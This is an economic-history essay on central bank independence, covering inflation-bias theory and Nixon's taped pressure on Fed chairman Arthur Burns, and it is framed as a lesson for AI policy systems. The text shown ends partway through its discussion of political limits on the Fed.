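# How governments have bent independent central banks, from Nixon and Burns to Erdoğan's Turkey, and what this predicts for AI policy systems

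## Central bank independence and how governments get around it

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) does this for the United States, the Bank of England for Britain and the European Central Bank for the countries that use the euro. Central banks also lend to commercial banks during financial panics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Fed began as an emergency lender and that managing the wider economy became its main job only in the later twentieth century.

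Over the past few decades, many governments have made their central banks independent, so that the banks set monetary policy without taking instructions from the government. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) summarise the usual explanation, which is that elected officials knew they would be tempted to stimulate the economy with surprise inflation, especially before elections, so they handed the decision to people who would resist. Dziuda and Pflueger add that independence has recently come under threat.

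This history is relevant to AI policy systems, which are AI systems that recommend or make public policy decisions under delegated authority. Like a central bank, such a system would pursue an objective that others can change. A government that disliked its output could retrain it, replace it or rewrite its instructions, and the central bank cases provide half a century of evidence on how governments use comparable powers.

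### Interest rates and elections

A central bank's policy rate is the short-term interest rate that it sets or steers. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. Central banks usually change their policy rates in small steps, often of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points).

When the central bank cuts its policy rate, commercial banks can borrow more cheaply and pass some of the saving on, so households take out larger mortgages and firms invest more. Some savers move their money abroad for a better return, which lowers the exchange rate and helps exporters. Debelle, in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a speech he gave as deputy governor of Australia's central bank, says most of the effect comes through two prices, the interest rate and the exchange rate. Firms then hire to meet the extra demand, and when they run short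 of workers and capacity, wages and prices start to rise. Raising the policy rate has the opposite effects. The real interest rate, which is the rate after allowing for inflation, is what matters to borrowers. A loan at 5% is fairly expensive when prices rise by 2% a year and very cheap when they rise by 10%.

A cut in interest rates raises employment before it raises inflation. A government that faces an election in the autumn would therefore like a rate cut the winter before, since most of the inflation will come after the vote. In 1975 the American economist William Nordhaus based a formal theory, the political business cycle, on this lag. The theory starts from the premise that "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power" (Nordhaus, 1989).

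In the theory described in *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years* (Drazen, 2001), voters judge a government by the economy's recent performance and largely forget the early years of its term. They also base their expectations of inflation on past inflation. Just before an election, the government loosens monetary policy, which pushes inflation above what people expected and creates a boom. Straight after the election, it tightens policy and causes a recession to bring expected inflation back down, so that it can create the next pre-election boom with less inflation. *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) presents a simplified version of the theory with two periods and a rate at which voters forget. The faster they forget, the wider the range of conditions under which the cycle appears.

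There is good evidence that voters reward recent growth. Drazen reports the economist Ray Fair's finding that an extra 1% of growth in the election year raises the vote for the party in the White House by about 1%, and that voters look back no more than a year or two. The evidence that governments regularly create booms before elections is much weaker. Across many tests in developed countries, output and employment show little sign of rising before elections on any regular schedule, and Dubois counts about as many early tests against the theory as for it. Drazen suggests several reasons, including that an American president does not control the Fed, that voters who have lived through one such cycle ought to punish the next attempt, and that governments can also win votes by spending. Yet he thinks observers were right to see heavy manipulation in 1972, when Richard Nixon ran for re-election.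 There can be a few large episodes like this even if the average effect across dozens of elections is weak. Debelle calls the temptation to manipulate the economy before elections one of the main motives for making central banks independent.

### The inflation bias

This problem can arise even without elections. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a well-informed government that cares only about the public's interests can still produce too much inflation, because people anticipate what it will do.

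They illustrate the point with a flood plain, where the best outcome is that nobody builds. A government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, but people know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible choice. So they build, and the government pays. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to follow it. In monetary policy, the equivalent is a promise to keep prices stable. Once people believe it and have fixed their wages accordingly, a little surprise inflation would raise employment.

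Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned the argument into a theory of why inflation was so high. A version in terms of output runs as follows. The policymaker chooses inflation to minimise

½π² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and b measures how strongly output responds to surprise inflation. The policymaker wants output to exceed its normal level by k, and λ is the weight on that aim relative to the aim of zero inflation. Barro and Gordon explain that even a benevolent policymaker might want k to be positive, because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work and so make the normal level of output too low.

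When the policymaker acts, expectations are already fixed. Treating πᵉ as given, the best choice of π satisfies

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

But people understand this calculation and expect its result, so πᵉ equals π. The surprise term drops out, leaving π = λbk. The output gain, b(π − πᵉ), is now zero, so the public gets the inflation without any extra output.

Suppose b = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, meaning the policymaker wants output 4% above normal. If people expected no inflation, the policymaker would choose 1.33% inflation and get 1.33% of extra output. But people can foresee this. If they expect 1.33%, the policymaker's best choice rises to 1.78%, and the process settles only at 2%, where the policymaker no longer gains by raising inflation further. Now suppose the government replaces this policymaker with a pliant successor whose λ is 2.

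| Policymaker | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, people trust a promise of zero | 0% | 1.33% | 1.33% |
| λ = 0.5, people expect what they get | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| λ = 2, first year, people still expect 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| λ = 2, expectations have caught up | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The third row shows why a government might want the successor. Output runs 2% above normal for about a year, which could be as long as the government needs. The fourth row shows where the economy ends up, with inflation at 8% and output back where it started.

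A policymaker's reputation can only partly prevent this. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) models a policymaker who loses the public's trust for one period after each broken promise. In the paper's example, the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation equals the loss in the next period. The policymaker discounts that loss because it comes later, so the promise cannot hold. A promise of moderately low inflation can hold if the policymaker cares enough about the future, but one who faces an election in a few months cares little or not at all. The paper also describes a second temptation that is unrelated to jobs, which is that surprise inflation shrinks the real value of government debt. With about $1 trillion of American public debt outstanding in 1981, an extra 1% of surprise inflation was worth roughly $10 billion to the Treasury.

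Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society itself does. In the example, a banker with λ = 0.1 would deliver 0.4% inflation without lowering average output. But when a shock hits, such as an oil shock, this banker will do less to protect employment than the public would want. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

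This step matters more to the case for independence than the earlier papers do. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, observe that the time-inconsistency argument supports a fixed rule for monetary policy, which a technical office could apply without independence. Who runs a central bank, and whether they can act freely, matters only when the bank needs discretion to respond to shocks. But a government that can appoint a banker with λ = 0.1 still has reasons to want one with λ = 2 and can later try to install one, so delegation is only as secure as the laws and customs that make it hard to reverse.

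### Goals, instruments and practice

Debelle and Fischer also distinguished goal independence from instrument independence, a distinction most later writers use. A bank has goal independence when it can choose the aim of policy, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose the means, such as the policy rate, to reach an aim that others may have set. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government specified what it had to achieve. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind.

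A central bank's mandate is the set of aims the law gives it, and a vague mandate leaves the bank some goal independence. Walsh (2005), in *Central bank independence*, gives the Fed as an example. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, among other things, but the Fed has to work out what that means. The British government, by contrast, sets an inflation target for the Bank of England, which decides how to meet it.

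The most widely used index of legal independence, by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, scores a central bank's charter on four points: how secure the governor's job is, who makes policy decisions, whether price stability is the main aim, and how freely the government can borrow from the bank. Walsh warns that a charter can be a poor guide to a bank's actual independence in countries where the rule of law is weak. For these countries, researchers often count how frequently governors leave office and take high turnover as a sign of political interference.

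That measure can miss banks that have given in to the government. A governor who does what the government wants will probably keep the job, so turnover at these banks can be low. An institution is captured when it keeps its formal independence but its decisions follow the wishes of those it was meant to be independent of.

### The democratic objection

The main objection to independence is that voters cannot elect or remove officials whose decisions greatly affect their lives. Interest rates affect who finds work and shift income between savers and borrowers. Reducing inflation can also cause large losses of output. Debelle and Fischer compared how much output countries lost for each percentage point they cut from inflation. In the early 1980s the United States lost about 1.8% of a year's GDP per point. Germany, whose Bundesbank was the model of an independent central bank, lost about 3.6%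 per point in its disinflation of 1981 to 1986. If independence had made the Bundesbank's promises more believable, Germany should have lost less. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a central bank can be too independent, and that a bank insulated from politics should not decide how deep a recession is acceptable.

The standard reply, which uses their own distinction, is that elected politicians should set the goal, while the bank should choose the means and answer publicly for the results. A Bank of England article, *Central bank independence and accountability*, treats this as a principal-agent relationship in which the bank, as agent, must account for its actions. Debelle adds that public servants in many fields carry out aims that politicians have chosen, and that this is uncontroversial.

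I find this reply more convincing for Britain and New Zealand, where the goal is specific, than for the United States, where the Fed has had to supply much of the detail itself.

The reply also concedes that if elected politicians rightly set the goal, a parliament that openly votes for a higher inflation target has not captured the central bank. It is harder to judge cases where a government leaves the official goal alone and tries to influence the people who pursue it, or changes the law mainly to remove them.

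### Five levers

Governments have used five levers to bend central banks:

- Persuasion and threat: Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Fed, before the 1972 election, and Donald Trump publicly attacked a later chairman, Jerome Powell, from 2018.
- Appointment: in Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government made its own economy minister governor of the central bank in 2013.
- Dismissal: in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed three governors between 2019 and 2021.
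- Change of law or mandate: Hungary's parliament rewrote the central bank law in 2011.
- Use of the bank's money: Argentina's government claimed part of the central bank's reserves in 2010 to pay its debts, and forced out the governor, Martín Redrado, who resisted.

*What is Central Bank Independence?*, from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), lists two protections besides goal and instrument independence. A bank has personnel independence if the government cannot remove its chief officers without cause, and financial independence if it controls its own budget. Even with personnel independence, the government can still choose the officers' successors when their terms end, and none of the four protections prevents a president from pressuring officers directly.

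The levers also act on different parts of the inflation-bias model. Appointment and dismissal change whose λ determines policy. A new mandate can change the λ that the law prescribes. Persuasion can change policy even when the banker's own views stay the same. Walsh describes a way to model this in which policy serves a weighted average of the bank's aims and the government's, and the bank is less independent the more weight the government's aims receive. A government that takes the bank's money can bypass the interest rate altogether.

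These methods also differ in how much evidence they leave. Dismissals and new laws are public and can be dated. A private conversation may leave only an interest rate lower than it would otherwise have been, and an outsider can seldom tell whether political pressure or an honest mistake caused it.

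## The Nixon tapes and other records of pressure on Arthur Burns

Private pressure on a central bank seldom leaves a record, but in 1971 Richard Nixon began secretly taping his conversations, including several with Arthur Burns, whom he had chosen to run the Federal Reserve. Burns was an eminent scholar of business cycles at Columbia University and had chaired President Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers. He took office at the Fed on 1 February 1970.

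Nixon already had a grievance about the timing of economic policy. In March 1960, when Nixon was vice president and preparing to run for president, Burns warned him that the economy would probably dip before November and urged easier credit and more defence spending. Eisenhower's cabinet would not act. Unemployment rose modestly, and Nixon thought this was one reason he lost. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) takes the warning from Nixon's own book. Nixon and Burns were still talking about it in March 1971.

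### How good the sources are

The tapes are the best evidence of what the men said, but many are hard to hear. Abrams found no official transcripts of the conversations he wanted, so he made his own. The telephone calls were very clear, but background noise and overlapping voices obscured many of the other recordings. His quotations from the calls of November and December 1971 are therefore more reliable than those from the Oval Office meetings of October 1971 and February 1972, where he sometimes had to mark a gap in the middle of a key sentence. His article covers seven conversations that he selected, whereas the Miller Center's *Arthur F. Burns*, an online catalogue of presidential recordings, lists dozens, some as late as May 1973. *Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971*, published by University of Virginia Press, is a better, scholarly transcript of one earlier conversation.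 Its editors marked each passage they could not make out.

The memoirs are weaker evidence. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's assistant for domestic affairs, published his in 1982, and the dialogue he gives from 1969 predates the tapes, so no recording can confirm it. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, published his in 1975. Burns also kept a diary, which is closer to the events but gives only his side. *What happened when Richard Nixon wanted more control over interest rates*, a 2025 radio report by Childs and Malone, describes one passage from the diary.

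The Fed's own records cover the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides how far to ease or tighten credit. Its voting members are the Fed's seven governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents. At the time, the Fed published a short record of each meeting about 90 days later, with the votes and the reasons for any dissent. A longer memorandum recorded who said what. These documents are reliable on votes and arguments, but a chairman had little reason to tell the committee about his calls with the president.

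### From the nomination to the price freeze

Ehrlichman's account, which Abrams quotes, starts on 23 October 1969, just after the announcement of Burns's nomination. Nixon complained that the previous chairman, William McChesney Martin, had always acted six months too late, and he told Burns that he was counting on him "to keep us out of a recession". He then mentioned "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and laughed. Since a senator might ask about their friendship at the confirmation hearing, he suggested that Burns send messages through Ehrlichman. If Ehrlichman remembered this correctly, Nixon intended from the start to communicate privately with Burns while keeping up the appearance of the Fed's independence.

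The conversation of 19 March 1971 fits that account, though Nixon's tone is friendly. He said he did not question Burns's loyalty, accepted that a Fed chairman must not undermine his own independence, and denied wanting "a presidential puppet". He also told Burns that this was the last chance for a conservative administration to survive and that they had to make the economy "look good next year". He said he could never have talked this way with Martin. Because everyone knew he and Burns were friends, he said, the press would seize on any difference between them, so he wanted a "united front" and a pause in public statements about future policy. He asked Burns to meet often with John Connally, the treasury secretary, whose political judgment he admired.

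Nixon also preferred the economy to move slowly for the moment and pick up later, and he proposed "goosing it" in the late summer and autumn of 1971 to affect 1972. "Exactly," said Burns. Nixon recalled that Burns had promised him 5% growth in the money supply, and Burns replied that he had already raised it to 6%. Nixon admitted that he could not tell whether 15% or 3% would be better. Noise from the president's helicopter soon drowned out the rest of the conversation.

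The Fed did not keep to this timetable. The federal funds rate rose from a monthly average of 3.71% in March 1971 to 5.57% in August, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Review* (1972). The committee was trying to slow the growth of the money supply, which ran at about 10% a year in the first seven months. Growth then almost stopped for the rest of the year, when Nixon had wanted a push. The St. Louis economists blamed the committee's practice of moving short-term interest rates in small steps, which they argued let money growth swing much further in both directions than the committee intended.

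During these years the White House also used the newspapers to put pressure on Burns. According to Abrams's summary of Safire's memoir, officials repeatedly leaked stories anonymously. One leak floated a plan to enlarge the Fed so that Nixon could fill the new seats, and another a plan to give the White House more control over it. Officials also planted a story that Burns was asking for a large pay rise, when he had in fact suggested a pay cut. Childs and Malone report that Burns wrote in his diary that someone had warned him of "bayonets" drawn against him in the White House and of a threat by Nixon to take over the Board by filling it with his own appointees. Because both Safire, a member of Nixon's staff, and Burns described the threat to the Board, it is better attested than the 1969 remark.

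On 15 August 1971 Nixon announced wage and price controls. They began with a 90-day freeze and continued in a looser form through 1972. The government removed them in stages during 1973. In the University of Delaware's *Nixon tapes research unearths economic surprises*, Abrams said that Nixon had predicted the controls would fail.

### The calls of late 1971

On 10 October 1971 Nixon met Burns in the Oval Office and told him, "I don't want to go out of town fast," apparently thinking of the election. Nixon dismissed talk of excess liquidity, meaning too much money in the banking system, as "just bullshit". Burns resisted, saying that the banks had plenty of liquidity and that he did not want interest rates to explode. "I could lose control of my Board," he added. When Nixon asked whether this meant a recession in 1972, Burns predicted a recovery.

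A month later Burns telephoned Nixon to say that the Board was cutting the discount rate, at which the Fed lends to commercial banks, by 25 basis points to 4.75%. He suggested that Nixon use the cut as an argument against fiscal stimulus in a coming meeting with Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas. So Burns was offering Nixon a rate cut while also asking him to hold back on stimulus through the budget.

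Burns called Nixon again on 10 December. Unemployment had risen from 5.8% to 6.0%, and Burns had cut the discount rate to 4.5%. "Good, good, good," said Nixon. Burns said he had made the cut partly to put the Open Market Committee "on notice" that he wanted "more aggressive steps" at its meeting the following Tuesday. Nixon told him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Burns complained that the officials running the price controls were squeezing businesses and holding back the recovery. "Time is getting short," he said. "We want to get this economy going."

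Both cuts would look routine from the Fed's published figures alone. The discount rate normally followed market rates, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed most of the 1971 changes to this. In Abrams's weekly figures, the federal funds rate fell from 5.32% in early October to 4.93% in early November and 4.59% by 10 December, so lowering the discount rate fit the usual practice. On the tape, however, Burns describes a further purpose to Nixon, who was eleven months from an election.

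### The committee meeting of 14 December

The memorandum of the meeting, as Abrams quotes it, supports what Burns had told Nixon about his tactics. Alfred Hayes, president of the New York Reserve Bank and the committee's vice chairman, expressed "surprise" at the discount-rate cut of four days earlier. He thought the members should have exchanged views before anyone acted. Each regional bank formally set its own discount rate, and only four of the twelve had adopted the lower rate by then. Hayes was inclined to advise his directors to leave New York's unchanged. He thought the economic data showed "the need for great caution" about any further easing.

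The committee still voted unanimously for easier policy. George Clay of Kansas City voted "reluctantly", and J. L. Robertson, a governor, voted with "considerable reluctance" and "serious doubts". The Federal Reserve's *Policy actions of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1972) was not public until 7 February 1972, and the official tally for December shows no dissents.

None of the objections that Abrams quotes mentions the White House. Hayes had been arguing for tighter policy well before the calls, and had dissented in April 1971 because he wanted higher short-term rates. The majority also had an ordinary reason to ease in December. Their figures showed no net growth in M1 (currency plus checking deposits) between August and November, and the committee had already voted in November for somewhat faster growth. Abrams, using data available decades later, has M1 growing at an annual rate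 of 4.6% in the second half of 1971. The December decision looks more reasonable on the committee's figures than on his.

Members disagreed openly at the next meeting, on 11 January 1972. The Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1972) shows that the federal funds rate had fallen from about 4⅜% to about 3⅝% in four weeks. The committee agreed to aim for bank reserves to grow at an annual rate of roughly 20% to 25% from December to January. Nine members voted for the directive and three against. Hayes said that policy had already eased rapidly, the outlook had improved, and lower rates might "rekindle inflationary expectations". Monroe Kimbrel of Atlanta feared excessive money growth later. Andrew Brimmer, a governor, shared the majority's aims and objected only to adopting a reserves target without more discussion.

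### Shultz, the Board seats and the February meeting

George Shultz, the White House budget director, conveyed much of the pressure to Burns between these dates. On Christmas Eve 1971 Nixon asked him by telephone whether they had turned Burns on the money supply "about as far as we can". Shultz said Burns had reported a vote to increase it and had put himself "on the line" for the result. They agreed to keep watching Burns, and Nixon said that next time he would "just bring him in".

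Shultz was also pleased that they had talked to Burns about how Board members get their seats, "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control". Nixon compared Burns with Warren Burger, the chief justice, and said he would not let him "name his people". This pressure was shrewd because Burns had said in October that he was worried about losing his Board. A governor had resigned in mid-November, and by the January meeting a new one, John Sheehan, was voting with Burns, who would have had a majority without him.

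On 14 February 1972 Nixon and Shultz discussed Burns again before Burns came into the Oval Office. Shultz said the money supply was beginning to move and that there was "so much at stake" in a strong economy that year. Nixon suspected that Burns's optimism about the economy was an excuse for not doing more. "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some," he said. Shultz said Burns had "glowed" when a colleague suggested Frederic Malek for the Board, because Burns expected to control Malek. Nixon never nominated Malek.

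Their suspicion was out of date, because by then the weekly federal funds rate had fallen to 3.43% and M1 had grown at an annual rate of 10% over the previous two months. M2, a broader measure that adds most savings deposits, had grown at 12.8%. Nixon told Burns that an "awful dry spell" in money growth in late 1971 might already have hurt them, since policy takes months to work. "I really don't care what you do in April," he said, but what happened before then could hurt them in November. The recording of that sentence is garbled in several places, though its general sense is clear. Burns answered that the banks were looking for customers, and that the economist Milton Friedman now thought M2 mattered more than M1. In their last taped private conversation before the election, on 29 September, neither man mentioned monetary policy.

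### Rates, money and prices, 1970 to 1974

Abrams gives the federal funds rate and unemployment as follows.

| Date | Federal funds rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | 8.71% | 3.9% |
| July 1970 | 7.23% | 5.0% |
| January 1971 | 4.82% | 5.9% |
| July 1971 | 5.07% | 6.0% |
| January 1972 | 4.05% | 5.8% |
| July 1972 | 4.49% | 5.6% |
| November 1972 | 5.06% | 5.3% |
| November 1973 | 9.71% | 4.8% |

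M1 grew by 4.5% in 1970 and 6.8% in 1971, and at an annual rate of 7.6% in the first half of 1972. M2 growth rose from 7.4% in 1970 to 13.4% in 1971. Real GDP grew by 7.7% in 1972, and Nixon won in a landslide. Consumer prices rose by 5.3% in 1970, 3.3% in 1971 and 3.6% in 1972, with price controls in force for the later part of 1971 and all of 1972. Inflation jumped to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974. A recession lasted from November 1973 to March 1975.

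The federal funds rate fell by 3.9 percentage points during 1970, a year of recession, before any of these recordings. Abrams counts the whole fall in interest rates from January 1970 as evidence of a pre-election expansion, but only the drop of roughly two points between August 1971 and February 1972 coincides with the taped pressure. The higher rates from the summer of 1972 are also weak evidence about whether Burns had given in. Nixon had said he did not mind what the Fed did after the spring, and a chairman with no interest in the election would also have had reason to tighten as the economy boomed.

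### Proof of pressure and proof of effect

The recordings prove that Nixon wanted faster money growth to help him win the election, that he told Burns so, and that he and Shultz planned to keep pressing him. Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012) go further in *The Political Business Cycle*, concluding that Nixon manipulated Burns and the Fed into creating a boom, knowing the risks and accepting the long-term costs. The tapes are good evidence of what Nixon knew and wanted, but they can't show whether the manipulation worked, because that depends on what the Fed would have done without his pressure.

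The gaps in the recordings also make it hard to infer from the timing that Nixon's pressure worked. The federal funds rate had been drifting down since September, and unemployment and the stalled money figures both argued for easing, so Burns may not have been giving in when he went from resisting in October to calling with news of rate cuts from November. Shultz's remarks also imply talks with Burns that no tape in the article captures, so Burns may have been under pressure even in months when the tapes record little. Even if Nixon did change Burns's mind, Burns still had to win over a committee whose members had their own reasons for their decisions.

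*Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation*, a study of Fed documents from 1969 to 1981, finds at least as much support for a political explanation of the inflation as for explanations based on economic misjudgment. That evidence concerns the whole period and cannot establish what drove the vote of December 1971. Abrams concedes that we may never know Burns's reasons for certain, but he asks whether Burns might have sided with Hayes without his tie to Nixon.

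## Whether Burns was coerced or believed in his own policy

Economists disagree on Abrams's question. One view is that Nixon coerced Burns, who knew that monetary policy was too loose but gave in. If so, Burns should have favored tighter policy in private than he carried out, and policy should have tightened for good once the pressure stopped. The opposing view is that Burns believed in his policy and would have done much the same without the pressure. He should then have made the same arguments in private as in public, and kept making them after Nixon left office. Or Nixon may have succeeded because he pushed Burns toward a policy he already leaned toward. In that case, Burns should have resisted while easing conflicted with his beliefs and given in once it no longer did.

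### Burns's change of mind

Burns's book *Prosperity Without Inflation* (1957) seems to support the view that Burns was coerced. In passages Abrams quotes, Burns wrote that runaway inflation was no danger unless monetary and fiscal policy became "utterly reckless", and that even gradual inflation could gather momentum and end in depression. Abrams argues from this that Burns knew better than to expand the money supply so quickly in 1971, when inflation was already a problem.

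By 1971, however, Burns had changed his mind about what caused inflation. The recession of 1970 had pushed up unemployment but barely slowed the growth of wages or prices. Burns concluded that the United States had cost-push inflation, which is caused by rising costs, especially wages, rather than excessive spending. He believed that strong unions could win large pay rises even when jobs were scarce, and that large companies could pass the cost on to customers. Higher interest rates would therefore destroy jobs without doing much to slow inflation.

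Burns's remedy was an incomes policy, meaning government limits on wages and prices, ranging from published guidelines to legal controls. He began calling for one in May 1970, against the wishes of Nixon's economic advisers and, at first, of Nixon himself. Time's *Crisis of Confidence*, a report from the period, noted that Burns had earlier considered even voluntary guidelines immoral.

Burns kept up the campaign even though Nixon pressed him to stop. Chris Hughes, who defends him in *Rethinking Arthur Burns, the "Worst" Fed Chair in History*, describes a speech Burns was about to give at Pepperdine College in California in December 1970. In it, Burns argued that the money supply was already growing quickly and set out an 11-point plan against inflation. Nixon telephoned to warn Burns not to contradict him in public. Burns read him several pages of the speech, flew to California and delivered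 it. In the summer of 1971 Nixon asked him outright to stop. Burns refused, and two days later he repeated his case to Congress.

Burns also made this argument in private. In a memorandum to Nixon of 22 June 1971, quoted in *Is the US Federal Reserve getting burned again?* (Taylor, 2021), he wrote that "the structure of the economy" had changed profoundly and recommended "a strong wage and price policy". If Burns had made up the theory to please Nixon, he would probably have dropped it when Nixon asked him to. But it was also convenient for him, because it blamed unions and companies for inflation that others blamed on the Fed.

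### The nonmonetary view of inflation

The fullest study of what Burns believed is by DiCecio and Nelson (2013), in *The Great Inflation in the United States and the United Kingdom*. They collected his speeches and testimony and found what they call a nonmonetary view of inflation, which he held from late 1970 until he left the Fed in 1978. They summarise it in an equation, which in simplified notation is

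π = b + αDy + βΔy + πᵉ + u

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, b is a constant, and u is cost pressures such as wage claims. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output exceeds or falls short of the level the economy can sustain, and Δy is the change in that gap. α and β are positive. D equals 1 when the gap is positive and 0 when it is negative.

In a boom, D is 1 and excess demand raises inflation, so Burns could sincerely tell Congress that printing too much money was inflationary. In a slump, D is 0 and the term αDy disappears. If a recession takes output to 5% below its sustainable level and holds it there, inflation falls a little while the slump deepens, because Δy is negative, but stops falling once the gap stops widening. To keep pushing inflation down, the Fed would have to deepen the slump every year. In the standard modern theory, by contrast, a steady 5%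 gap keeps reducing inflation.

DiCecio and Nelson therefore reject the idea that Burns knowingly accepted inflation in exchange for jobs, as the policymaker does in the inflation-bias model. Burns repeatedly denied that this trade-off existed, and in 1976 he told Congress that the aim should be zero inflation. In August 1974, when inflation was 12%, he attributed only 3 to 3.5 points of it to money growth.

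*Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (2003) uses records of the Open Market Committee's deliberations and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that the Fed perceived political pressure as well as a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The difference may come partly from the sources, since DiCecio and Nelson rely mostly on Burns's public statements, in which any chairman would have had reason to blame the unions. The memorandum to Nixon makes it harder to dismiss his theory as a public excuse, but a committee can vote for reasons its chairman does not share.

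Scholars also disagree about when Burns adopted these views. According to DiCecio and Nelson, the economists Christina and David Romer think he already held them when he arrived at the Fed, while Nelson thinks he adopted them soon afterwards. Nixon's pressure on him as Fed chairman cannot have produced views he already held. But if he adopted them during 1970, he had just become responsible for inflation and the president wanted easier money, which would have made the theory attractive. The Time report suggests that he did change his mind, but the recession's failure to slow inflation was also a good reason to reconsider, and officials elsewhere reasoned the same way. DiCecio and Nelson find almost the same doctrine at the British Treasury in the 1970s, when British inflation peaked above 20%. However, Britain's elected government set interest rates, so we cannot tell from the British case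 what the doctrine would have done without politics.

### Easing under price controls

The wage and price controls of August 1971 removed Burns's main reason for refusing to ease monetary policy. *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977) describes them as the first in the United States in peacetime. They lasted until April 1974.

*Arthur Burns and Inflation* (1998), by the Fed economist Robert Hetzel, describes Burns as fiercely opposed to inflation but convinced that it came from special factors largely outside the Fed's control. In a passage that the economist David Glasner quotes in *Arthur Burns and How Things Fell Apart in the 1970s*, a post on the blog Uneasy Money, Hetzel calls the wage and price controls "the prerequisite for the expansionary monetary policy" that both Congress and the White House wanted. With the controls in force, Burns did not expect monetary expansion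 in 1972 to be inflationary.

This fits the order of events. In March 1971 Burns promised Nixon that if their aims ever conflicted, he would be "right here". Hughes points out that Burns then explained to Nixon why he would not lower interest rates, and the federal funds rate rose until August. In November, with the price freeze in force, he called Nixon with news of a cut in the discount rate. The next day he justified the cut in a New York Stock Exchange speech quoted by DiCecio and Nelson. He said the freeze had been "extremely effective" and interest rates had fallen because "the inflationary premium has been squeezed out". By this reasoning, expected inflation had fallen too, so the real interest rate was no lower than before and the cut did not really loosen policy.

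In *Ralph Hawtrey Wrote the Book that Arthur Burns Should Have Read* (Uneasy Money, 2019), Glasner suggests that Burns had bargaining power of his own. He argues that Burns's refusal to provide a strong stimulus without an incomes policy led Nixon to drop his opposition to controls. If so, Burns obtained the controls he had wanted for over a year in return for giving Nixon easy money.

Glasner still thinks Burns's reasoning was incoherent. By the end of 1972, total spending was growing by more than 11% a year. If real output can grow by 4%, the other 7% must become higher prices or, where price controls prevent that, shortages. This is a strong objection to the policy, but Burns could have been sincere and wrong. Spending kept growing at about that rate through 1973, after Nixon had been re-elected, so the election cannot be the whole explanation.

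### How much slack the Fed thought it had

Burns might also have eased because he thought the economy had more room to grow than it did. The economist Athanasios Orphanides compared the estimates officials had at the time with later revisions. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the U.S. Great Inflation* (Weise 2008) explains that he found Fed staff consistently underestimated the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. They therefore overestimated the slack in the economy.

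The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows how much such an error could matter. In its original form it sets the policy rate at

2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

The rule assumes a normal real interest rate of 2% and an inflation target of 2%. It satisfies the Taylor principle because an extra point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points.

Consumer prices rose by 3.3% in 1971, and unemployment was 5.8% in January 1972. An official who took full employment to mean 4% unemployment, a common assumption at the time, would have considered unemployment 1.8 points too high. A rule of thumb then in use held that each extra point of unemployment meant about 3% of lost output, which implies an output gap of −5.4%. With that gap, the interest-rate rule gives 2 + 3.3 + 0.65 − 2.7 = 3.25%. The actual federal funds rate in mid-February was 3.43%. The table shows the results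 under other, illustrative assumptions.

| Unemployment at full employment | Output gap | Inflation used | Policy rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −5.4% | 3.3% | 3.25% |
| 5.5% | −0.9% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 4% | −5.4% | 5% | 5.8% |

An official with the first set of beliefs could have thought the rates of February 1972 were about right. If full employment meant 5.5% unemployment, those rates were about two points too low. The last row keeps the optimistic view of slack but assumes that the controls were hiding inflation of 5%, which gives a rate more than two points above the actual one. So overestimating slack could justify the easing only for someone who also took the controlled inflation figure at face value, as Burns did in his November speech.

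The close match in the first row does not mean that the Fed followed such a rule. Levin and Taylor (2009) note in *Falling Behind the Curve* that earlier studies found that a Taylor rule with a fixed inflation goal describes interest rates from 1965 to 1980 poorly. The Fed's overestimate of slack also does not rule out a role for politics, because overestimating slack leads to low interest rates only if the central bank gives unemployment a lot of weight. Weise argues that the Fed gave it that weight partly for political reasons.

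### Political limits on the Fed

Weise studied the chairmen's speeches and the committee's records, concentrating on the moments when the Fed began or abandoned an attempt to reduce inflation. He thinks Burns understood that tight money could stop inflation but doubted that politicians would let the Fed keep money tight for long enough. The Fed therefore settled for what Weise calls gradualism, slowing the economy a little but never deliberately risking a recession. Burns feared that Congress or the White House would otherwise retaliate against the Fed or respond to a recession with spending that undid its work.

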